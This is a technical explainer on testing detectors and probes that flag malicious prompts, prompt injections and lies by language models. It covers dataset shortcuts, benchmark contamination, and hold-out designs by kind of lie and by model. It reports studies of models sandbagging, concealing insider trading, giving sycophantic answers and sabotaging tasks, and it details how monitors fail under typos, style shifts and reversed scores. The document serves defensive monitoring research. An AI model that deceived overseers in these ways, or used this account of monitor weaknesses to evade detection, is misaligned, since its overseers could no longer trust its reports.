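Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all its weight depended on one dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma. The cutoff matters a lot, since the Llama figure is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

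Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the classifier's performance on held-out datasets, because other features carried much the same information. The average AUROC on mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Retention also can't detect a cue that all the datasets share. If every dataset used the line "stay in character", a feature for that line would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out, so its retention would be close to 1, like that of a genuine sign of attack. Conversely, a genuine sign of an attack that occurs in only one dataset will have low retention.

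### How large a dataset group should be

Leave-one-dataset-out validation depends on what counts as one dataset. Mosscap and a smaller collection called Gandalf consist of attempts to extract a secret password and use the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). Fomin merged them. Otherwise, a probe tested on Mosscap would have been trained on Gandalf examples with the same system prompt.

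Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories of attack, which lowered the pooled AUROC by another 2.8 points. Accuracy fell by only about a point on jailbreaks and on indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material, but it fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on plain harmful requests. The two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar activations, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other. Holding out a single dataset was therefore about right for jailbreaks but too little for harmful requests, by the test that ecologists applied to elk.

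Another reason the published gaps may be too small is that Fomin's comparison across models used the same held-out datasets to choose each model's layer and to measure its accuracy. On Llama, that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and token position.

Fomin's probes were trained on many datasets, and a detector trained on fewer can fail much more badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from one harmless dataset and one malicious one, so the dataset predicted the label perfectly. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used in training, no classifier caught more than 44% of the harmful requests. One classifier, built on Gemma-3-27B, caught 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench. These figures are recall at a fixed threshold, so the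 classifiers may have been better at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones than the figures suggest.

### When a detector has trained on the benchmark

Copied examples are easiest to miss when one group trains a detector and another tests it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released detectors of prompt injection. PIGuard, one of these detectors, came first on BIPIA, a benchmark with malicious instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of the injections at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents.

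PIGuard's developers have published its training data, so Liu could search it. The data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contains, word for word, 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none of the attacks in the test half.

Liu got 95.1% using only the test half. With the training half included, PIGuard caught 97.9%, so copied attacks added less than three points. The shared source probably helped far more, because both halves come from the same generator and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. An official test set can therefore contain no copied attacks and still be no harder than a random split.

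Another comparison supports the same conclusion. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks in the InjecAgent collection, but as short prompts rather than inside tool output. Liu planted all 62 in product names in a simulated online shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with attacks that weren't in it. With only nine attacks in the second group, the comparison can't rule out a small benefit from training on the wording, but a large one is unlikely.

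Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the detector's training sources, but those sources do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Training on this format is legitimate, since a detector for agents should learn from agents' inputs, but it limits what the results show. High recall on tool outputs doesn't establish high recall on other inputs, and Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA.

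### Cues that every group shares

A group can come from a new dataset and still share a cue with all the others. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean test data for probes trained on Gemma 3 models, but the scores fell sharply when the style changed. According to an online summary of the paper, the mean AUROC across eight new styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The original training examples were all in a neutral style, so no split of them could have exposed the problem.

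Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to between 0.979 and 0.983. This suggests that the activations already contained a usable signal, but that probes trained on the narrower data relied on a less stable one.

It is less clear that the signal was deception. The labels come mostly from system prompts that told the model to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in the main dataset, the model may have answered truthfully anyway. A probe that detected the instruction to lie would presumably score well in every style, because they all include that instruction.

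If a model always follows instructions to answer truthfully, the correct answer and the answer it was told to give are the same in every training example. A probe could track either, and no way of splitting those examples into training and test sets would show which. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies this situation and recommends keeping one trained probe fixed and scoring it under conditions where the two answers differ.

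Ordinary typing errors can expose a narrow training set too. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe for malicious prompts on 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They made about three small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighboring key or ending a question with a period. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to about 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance.

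The probe was fragile partly because it used only the activation at the last token of the user's message, and several of the edits were close to that token. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a point of recall on these edits, but a typo in every second word lowered their recall by 3.8 to 16.8 points. Training the original probe on randomly edited prompts raised its recall on the edited test prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%.

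All those results come from random splits. Leaving out whole datasets hurt the probes far more than adding a few typos did. When David and colleagues held out datasets with no added typos, the AUROC of their five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. The last-token probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 38.9% on the datasets that mix both classes.

The identity of the monitored model can also be a shared cue if some models supply most of the lies. The method researchers use to plant backdoors can be one too.

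### Removing duplicates

A team should remove copied examples before splitting the data, which takes little effort. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts across the 18 datasets were exact duplicates, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so these duplicates probably made the held-out scores slightly too high. Fomin expects removing them to widen the gap.

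A search for exact copies misses paraphrases and new attacks written from an old template. It also requires access to the training data, and Liu could audit only two of the 15 detectors. PIGuard's result on the test half of BIPIA shows how much advantage can remain when a search finds no copied attacks.

### Cue-only baselines and source prediction

A more informative check is to train a second detector on surface features alone, such as length or word counts. If it performs as well as the real detector, the test can't show that the real detector uses anything deeper. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier using only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

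Two detectors can have the same average score while using different features. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that classify whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They left out one of 11 data distributions at a time, and their probe and a word-count baseline both had a mean AUROC of 0.728. But on one set of regulatory cases the probe scored 0.783 and the baseline 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the baseline 0.865. The two were clearly using different information. The tie is still a poor result for the probe, because a team could get the same average without looking inside the model.

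The baseline also has to include the right cue. Before running their main test, Sadhu and colleagues decided that their probe should beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains. It beat it in 11. In most domains, the strongest baseline was a sentiment measure fitted to movie reviews. Baselines that used only word counts and length would have missed the sentiment cue. An earlier version of the analysis had accidentally dropped the sentiment baseline, which helped the probe appear to pass with 13 domains.

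Training a classifier to predict the source from the detector's features, as Fomin did, shows whether a shared source could be a problem, but it doesn't detect a shared cue. A line that appears equally often in every dataset doesn't help tell the datasets apart, so the source classifier could fail completely even if the detector relied on that line.

### Rewriting the test data

A team can also change a surface feature and see whether the detector's scores change. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, and on one set a Llama-based classifier's accuracy rose from 21% to 98%. Single alarming words also triggered false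 positives, at rates between 40% and 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Together, these results are good evidence that the classifiers relied on phrasing more than on harm. When asked directly, the models could distinguish the original datasets with at least 96.5% accuracy, so the classifiers probably failed because of the features they had learned to use.

Rewriting can introduce cues of its own. Part of the recovery could come from the style of GPT-4o's paraphrases resembling that of the harmless training data. Rewriting can also change the labeled behavior. David and colleagues had another language model compare the monitored models' responses to clean and misspelled prompts, and it judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of cases. But with a typo in every second word, some models complied with malicious requests that they had refused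 when the spelling was correct, so a detector of bad responses would need new labels for those examples.

### Matched pairs and crossed designs

The team can also collect pairs of examples that differ only in the behavior, rather than altering a finished test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 such pairs to build a probe for whether a model is processing a test or a real user's request. The prompts in each pair share the same task, style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests one situation or the other. This rules out length as a shortcut, but the probe can still rely on the wording. If the test version of a prompt mentions a benchmark, the probe may mainly detect the word "benchmark".

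Both members of a pair should also stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise each test example has a near copy in the training data.

A crossed design goes further by collecting every combination of the behavior and the suspected cue. Probes for evaluation awareness usually train on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so format alone predicts the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) crosses format with whether the prompt is a test, adding casual-looking tests and real requests in benchmark format. However, its casual tests and casual real requests come from different datasets, so a probe could still separate them by source. For lie detection, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds training questions on which the model has to give the opposite of the right answer, to keep truth from correlating with obedience or with likely-sounding text.

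Sadhu and colleagues built the cleanest example. They had found that deleting the rule from each regulatory case barely changed their probe's AUROC, which went from 0.952 to 0.955, so the probe was judging whether a case sounded like a violation. They then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, with labels that depend on both. A set might look like this:

| Rule | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
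|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the answer alone. As expected, a word-count baseline scored exactly 0.500. The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models, and the best probe retrained on the crossed data reached 0.670. A language model judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849, on a sample of 40 sets, when it could reason step by step. The task is therefore solvable, and the low scores are due to the detectors.

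A crossed design removes the correlation between a cue and the label only for the cues its designers thought of. In every task, the team could put the line "stay in character" in half of the prompts that elicit lies and half of those that elicit honest answers. The detector that looks only for the line would then score 0.50, and giving the line weight would not help logistic regression separate lies from honest answers.

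## Leaving out a task or kind of misbehavior

The team has been leaving out one kind of lie at a time, but it chose the kinds itself, and a single kind can include dissimilar behaviors. For example, deliberately losing a chess game and denying knowledge of a dangerous chemical both count as sandbagging, but the denial looks more like a publicist lying about a fact than like a bad chess move.

A held-out behavior is a good test of a detector if it shares the misbehavior with the training examples and as little else as possible. Lies, for example, can share a topic, the way they were elicited, an outward form or a reason for lying. A team can split its examples by any of these features, and each split supports a different claim about how the detector generalizes.

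### Four ways to divide a collection of lies

Splitting the data by topic is the easiest way to hold something out, and probably the weakest test. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on lies about two others. The AUROC is 1.000 for all six pairings of training and test subjects. But the lies share a template, and the researchers concede that the probe may have learned the template. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%.

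How the lie is elicited makes more difference. Researchers can tell a model to lie, put it under pressure, train it to keep a secret, or wait for it to lie unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on both instructed and spontaneous deception and tests whether they transfer between the two. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe, trained on instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to convince the user of something, but only 0.374 on factual lies told under pressure.

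The outward form of a lie is what a reader sees, such as a false statement, a denial of knowledge, a wrong multiple-choice answer or an omission. In one public dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they have answered correctly elsewhere. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B in this dataset were denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 there. A held-out form therefore needs honest examples in the same form, such as true statements of "I do not know the answer."

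Finally, lies can be divided by the model's reason for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses four test sets that differ in the reason for the lie and in its subject. In one, the model lies because its instructions tell it to persuade the user. In another, fine-tuning has taught it the user's gender and instructions tell it to keep that secret. The other two place it in harmful contexts, such as helping to build a bioweapon. The model's reason is closest to what safety researchers care about, but it is also the hardest to verify, because a transcript doesn't show why the model wrote what it did.

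The choice of division changes what a good score would mean for the team:

| Left out | Related examples still in training | Claim that a high score would support |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging at chess | Sandbagging on other tasks | It catches deliberate underperformance in a new subject |
| All sandbagging | None | It catches deliberate underperformance after learning only from other kinds of lie |
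| Sycophantic answers about physics | Sycophantic answers about other subjects | It catches agreement with a wrong user on a new topic |
| All sycophancy | None | It catches lies that please a user after learning from lies with other motives |
| Factual lies told under pressure | Factual lies told on instruction | It catches similar false claims when nobody has asked for them |
| All factual lies | None | It catches plain false claims after learning from other kinds of lie |

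### The August 2026 lie-detector study

Hopkins and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie catches others. They suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the monitored model hadn't written. So they elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. The settings covered the team's four kinds of lie, as well as role-play, such as continuing an essay on a conspiracy theory, and debates in which the system prompt told the model to lie.

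The labels came from the contradiction check and GPT-5 review described earlier. The researchers chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges because it agreed most closely with a human annotator. It matched the annotator on 100% of the sycophancy examples, 90% for sandbagging, 80% for factual lies and 70% for false explanations. The annotator labeled only ten examples of each behavior, so a single disagreement changes a figure by ten points.

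They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the lie types and tested them on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but leveled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the held-out types. This was barely better than using a suitable prompt without fine-tuning, and larger models often did better with only a prompt. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, which left too little room to tell whether fine-tuning would help it.

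The researchers also trained detectors on one type of lie and tested them on all the others. These detectors didn't generalize either, and combining more types in training didn't help.

Some detectors did transfer between tasks. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. Sandbagging was almost impossible to detect after training on other types, but detectors trained on ASCII capability denial, in which the model denies an ability it has, worked well on sandbagging at chess. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that these detectors learned something about denied ability. But the chess prompts also draw the board in ASCII characters, so the two tasks may share a format too.

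A random split of 12 settings into halves would put a given pair of closely related settings on opposite sides 6 times in 11. The average scores of 0.70 to 0.75 may therefore combine good scores on types with a close relative in training and poor scores on types without one.

#### Three explanations and the label noise

One of three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer for the failure is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the false explanations, the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information that the star affected the answer. Consistent with this, prompts that asked whether "the AI" had lied worked better than prompts that asked the model about itself, and some detectors missed false explanations even after training on them. But lack of access can't explain the failures on factual lies, where the model gives the right answer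 when asked neutrally.

Another possibility is that some of the labeled lies are reflexive and may have little in common with deliberate ones. Role-play may also change what a model believes. A model playing a publicist might temporarily represent the company's story as true. The label "lie" would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to recognize a change of context, which would explain why training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The study did not test the explanations against each other, and all of them could be partly right. Under any of them, a detector can score well on familiar types of lies by learning their surface form. The transfer results support this, since surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

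Random labeling errors are probably too rare to explain the low held-out scores. Suppose a share e of the labels were wrong at random, equally often for lies and honest answers. In balanced data, even a detector that identified every lie correctly would have an AUROC of only about 1 − e. If a quarter of the labels were still wrong, about as many as GPT-5's review changed, the ceiling would be 0.75, close to the held-out result. But no detector can predict random errors, and the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types with labels from the same procedure, so random errors probably affect no more than about 5% of the labels.

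Systematic labeling errors would be more serious. If the labels treat every agreement with the user as a lie, a detector can learn to recognize agreement, score 0.95 on sycophancy and fail on everything else. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model favors its own earlier answers, so systematic errors seem plausible there.

### Apollo's probes and five smaller models

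Apollo Research had reported a much more hopeful result a year earlier. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other containing short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations.

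The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The calibration error described earlier affects recall but not AUROC. The test was demanding because the insider trading and sandbagging examples differ from the training data in topic, form and how they were elicited. The researchers still judged the probes too weak to be a robust defense.

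Tests in August 2026 on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, were far less encouraging. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but only 0.468 across the 30 tests on datasets the probe had not been trained on. On all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score sandbagging examples lower than examples without sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

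These results don't refute Apollo's. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies. The role-play examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even on the smallest model, which suggests that the dataset contains a shortcut.

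The choice of layer may matter as well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also trained a role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the five-model test. They used a layer about halfway through the network, while the five-model test used one just over a quarter of the way through. Other details of the training differed too, so the layer may not fully explain the gap.

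### What a reversed score implies

Reversed scores appeared again in July 2026, in Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The contest ranked detectors by average AUROC across held-out datasets, to reward methods that worked on new scenarios and models. EleutherAI, an open AI research group, led for most of the month. Its best entry reached a mean AUROC of 0.945 on the validation data, but a rival reached about 0.97 on the last day.

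EleutherAI's entry relied mainly on a judge. Its linear probes often did well on the development data and then fell toward chance or reversed on a leaderboard dataset. The final entry used only one, and only for transcripts in which the model used tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. After the contest, the group ran five of the probes on a wider collection covering 28 kinds of test data. Each did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one.

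A reversed score, unlike a score at chance, shows that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers, but the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Multiplying a probe's scores by −1 changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, so the AUROC of 0.157 would become 0.843. But the team would need labeled examples of the new behavior to know that it should flip the sign. Until then, using the reversed detector is worse than having none, because it flags honest answers more readily than lies.

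A probe can score low on a deceptive model even when the model still represents the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, models play a game in which they should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. One probe was trained only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer always match. Its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it had more training examples, including labeled conversations with rivals.

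Good validation scores on the training behavior didn't show which probes would fail on other conversations. In one experiment with a single model and prompt, two probes were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The layer a probe reads can also reverse its score. On the false denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.109, while one built the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936. But the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

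*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* looks for the features behind such failures by testing eight earlier probes on data where the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks obedience would rate the wrong answer as more honest. A second test makes the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third has the model play a character who privately believes something false. Every probe failed at least one test.

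Labels can cause a reversal too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. They labeled true statements in this dataset as lies because they violate the user's expectations. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It's unclear whether the probe failed or correctly learned an unusual definition of lying.

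### One general detector or several specific ones

Researchers disagree about whether to build one detector for all lies or a set of detectors for particular kinds. Natarajan and colleagues favor separate detectors. They wrote a pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. They then trained one probe on each pair and tested each probe on ten datasets.

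Their baseline probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected from these and other wordings, had a mean of 0.721, and picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On factual lies told under pressure, a probe trained on instructions to give convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.697, and the baseline scored 0.374. EleutherAI also recommends combining several narrow probes, because its attempts at a single general probe failed on subtler lies.

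But someone has to know which probe to use. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a probe could be chosen in advance, using synthetic examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of the 16 kinds and ranked among the top three for 8. This supports choosing a probe in advance when the kind of deception is known, but it doesn't help a team that next faces a kind outside those 16.

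Ying and colleagues give the best argument that a general detector is possible. They trained probes on truth in five domains, which were definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. It did not work well on sycophantic lies or on the dataset with the dishonest-person prompt, where AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on every domain together did well on all of them. So a single direction in the activations can separate honest from dishonest examples in every domain, even though training on one domain usually doesn't find it.

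That result doesn't show whether the joint probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data. Al Zami and colleagues came closer to testing this. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets and tested on the remaining one had a mean of 0.850. More varied training data helped there, unlike in Hopkins and colleagues' study.

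Hollinsworth and colleagues used a much more varied dataset, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of known falsehood. Their best probe detected sabotage by agents with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of simulated environments and 0.980 in another, slightly better than judges that read only the agents' actions. Performance improved as the training set grew, with every family represented at each size. The training data contained no such sabotage episodes, so the results are strong evidence that a broad detector can detect some kinds of misbehavior it wasn't trained on.

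The training and test tasks have some things in common, though. About three-quarters of the training transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. In the sabotage tests, the researchers inserted a similar question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and applied the probe to the reply. A few training families also include assistants that misreport earlier tool use. Using follow-up questions is sensible, because a developer can ask the same question in deployment. But it means the probe was tested on sabotage, which was new to it, through a familiar form of reply.

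The two positions are compatible. A general direction may exist, and a probe trained on narrow data may still learn something more specific. A matched detector is a reasonable choice for a known threat, while a broad detector looks more promising for an unknown one. Evidence that the broad detector works has to come from behaviors that played no part in building it.

### Remedies and the labels they use

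Several groups have tried to make probes transfer better without collecting examples of every kind of lie. Their results mean different things depending on whether labels from the held-out task influenced the method.

Yoo and Skapars took the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and looked for a small subset that would help a role-play probe detect other kinds of deception. One method added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUROC on labeled examples of the target task. It raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832. The researchers measured the result on separate examples, but they call it an upper bound because the method used the target task's labels to choose the components.

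Their other method used no target data. A language model read the training examples at each end of a component, described the contrast and rated how well it would generalize. Training on the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC on sandbagging to only 0.662, a quarter of the way to the upper bound. The method worked much better on reports about insider trading, where the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, 78% of the way to the upper bound.

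Natarajan and colleagues' 0.797 is also an upper bound, because they picked each dataset's best probe using that dataset's test labels. Their 0.721 also depends partly on the test tasks, because they chose that probe using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets, though they didn't reuse those examples in the test.

Persona axes are learned from role-play instead of labeled lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. Probes restricted to three of those directions transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, although some scores on the training dataset fell.

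Al Zami and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.3-70B. At layer 20, the published direction reversed on false denials of knowledge (AUROC 0.148), so they added characters who deny knowledge they have, along with honest counterparts. At layer 40, the expanded direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, but on these denials it mostly followed the wording. When they compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", it scored 0.721, within the range of random directions. They had also chosen the new characters after seeing where the old direction failed, so the benchmark influenced the design even though no test labels entered the calculation.

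The contest's final datasets were a cleaner test because the researchers fixed their protocol before reading any test data. On the eight datasets they could use, the expanded persona direction averaged 0.705, while an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784. Keeping the models' reasoning text in the input raised the persona direction's average to 0.799.

| Method | Use of labels from the test tasks | AUROC |
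|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, one probe for all domains | Trained on them | Above 0.9 on most domains, close to each domain's best probe |
| Yoo and Skapars, components chosen by trial | Chose components with them | 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging |
| Natarajan and colleagues, best probe for each dataset | Chose probes with them | 0.689 to 0.797 on average |
| Natarajan and colleagues, one probe for every dataset | Chose the probe with examples from three of ten datasets | 0.689 to 0.721 on average |
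| Yoo and Skapars, components chosen by a language model | None | 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging |
| Al Zami and colleagues, persona direction in the contest | None | 0.705, against 0.784 for an ordinary probe |

The methods that used test labels show that the activations contain a usable signal. Only the methods that didn't use test labels show how well a detector would work on an unfamiliar task, and their gains were smaller or less consistent.

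### Choosing near and far behaviors

A near hold-out is a behavior with a close relative in the training data, and a far hold-out has none. Sandbagging at chess is a near hold-out if the detector trained on another task in which a model falsely denies having an ability. It becomes a far hold-out once the team removes every such task from the training data. Both tests are useful, but a good score on a near hold-out doesn't show that the detector can catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. Similarly, in Fomin's study of malicious prompts, accuracy on plain harmful requests dropped sharply only when both datasets of such requests were left out.

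A shared label is a poor guide to how similar two datasets are. Mahadik and Skapars found that their five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with probes transferring well within a cluster but poorly between them. Similarity can also depend on the model. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chatbot.

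Ying and colleagues propose a way to measure how similar two probes are. If the probes have weights w_A and w_B, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, the similarity is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted AUROC on a new dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the weights. It is less useful for prediction than the R² suggests, because w_B comes from a probe trained on the test task. The team could use it to find which of its four kinds of lie were similar, but can't calculate their similarity to false work reports without labeled examples of those reports.

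A team can choose its hold-outs as follows:

1. Describe every task by its topic, elicitation, outward form, likely reason and source, before looking at any transfer scores.
2. Group tasks that match on most of these, and merge two groups if training on one turns out to work nearly as well on the other as training on the other itself.
3. For the near test, leave out one task and keep its relatives in training. For the far test, leave out the whole group, so that close relatives stay on the same side of the split.
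4. Report the score for each behavior separately, and name the most similar task that remained in training.

The team should use transfer scores only to merge groups, not to split them. Merging makes the test harder, but splitting a group after seeing a bad far score would let the team replace that score with a better near score.

An average can hide a group on which the detector does poorly, or even one on which it ranks misbehavior below good behavior. For example, AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as random guessing. In the July contest, a baseline judge averaged 0.758 across the validation data, but 0.961 on one dataset and about 0.56 on the other.

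Suppose the team has several sandbagging tasks, including chess and coding. It tests on the same chess transcripts each time and keeps the amount of training data constant, so that only the contents of the training data change:

| Left out of training | Most similar task still in training | AUROC on chess sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chess transcripts used for testing | Sandbagging at chess | 0.94 |
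| All chess sandbagging | Sandbagging at coding | 0.87 |
| All sandbagging | Factual lies that deny knowledge | 0.60 |

The 0.87 score supports using the detector for sandbagging in another subject. For false work reports, the team's most similar task is probably the false explanations, in which the model also misdescribes how it did something. But the explanations are short multiple-choice answers, a very different format from the work reports, so the team should give more weight to its far scores, including the 0.60.

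## Leaving out a model

The team is worried about false work reports from an agent that will probably run on a newer model than any in the team's collection. So the team also needs to know whether its detector works on a model left out of the training data.

The claim that a detector works on a new model could mean either of two things. The team may have frozen the detector's weights and threshold, applied it to the new model and gotten good scores. Or the team may have collected labeled transcripts from the new model, trained a new detector on them by the same method and gotten good scores, in which case the claim is about the training method, not a fixed detector.

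Leave-one-model-out tests a fixed detector, because the held-out model contributes nothing to training. To test a recipe for training detectors, researchers repeat the whole procedure on one model after another, as Fomin did with probes for malicious prompts on four models. A recipe that works is useful, but every time the team changes models, it has to get the new model to misbehave on demand so that it can gather new labels.

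### Why a probe is tied to one model

An ordinary linear probe supports only the recipe claim, because it has one weight for each number in the activation vector and the length of that vector varies between models. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers at each layer and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096.

Equal sizes don't solve the problem, because each model arranges its information differently. The example probe in the first section had weights (1, −2) and a bias of 0.5, and it gave the activations (3, 1) a score of 1.5. If another model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, its activations for the same transcript are (1, 3), and the score is 1 − 6 + 0.5 = −4.5. Separately trained models differ by much more than a swap. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved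 between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same vector size and number of layers.

There are ways around this that need no labels from the new model. Bakker and Louizos run every model on the same few hundred examples, called anchors, and describe each new input by its angles to them:

coordinate i = arccos[ g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) ]

Here g(x) is the vector formed by joining the activations from all layers for input x, and a_i is the i-th anchor. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the angles, and the number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors. A probe trained on these coordinates can therefore run on any model.

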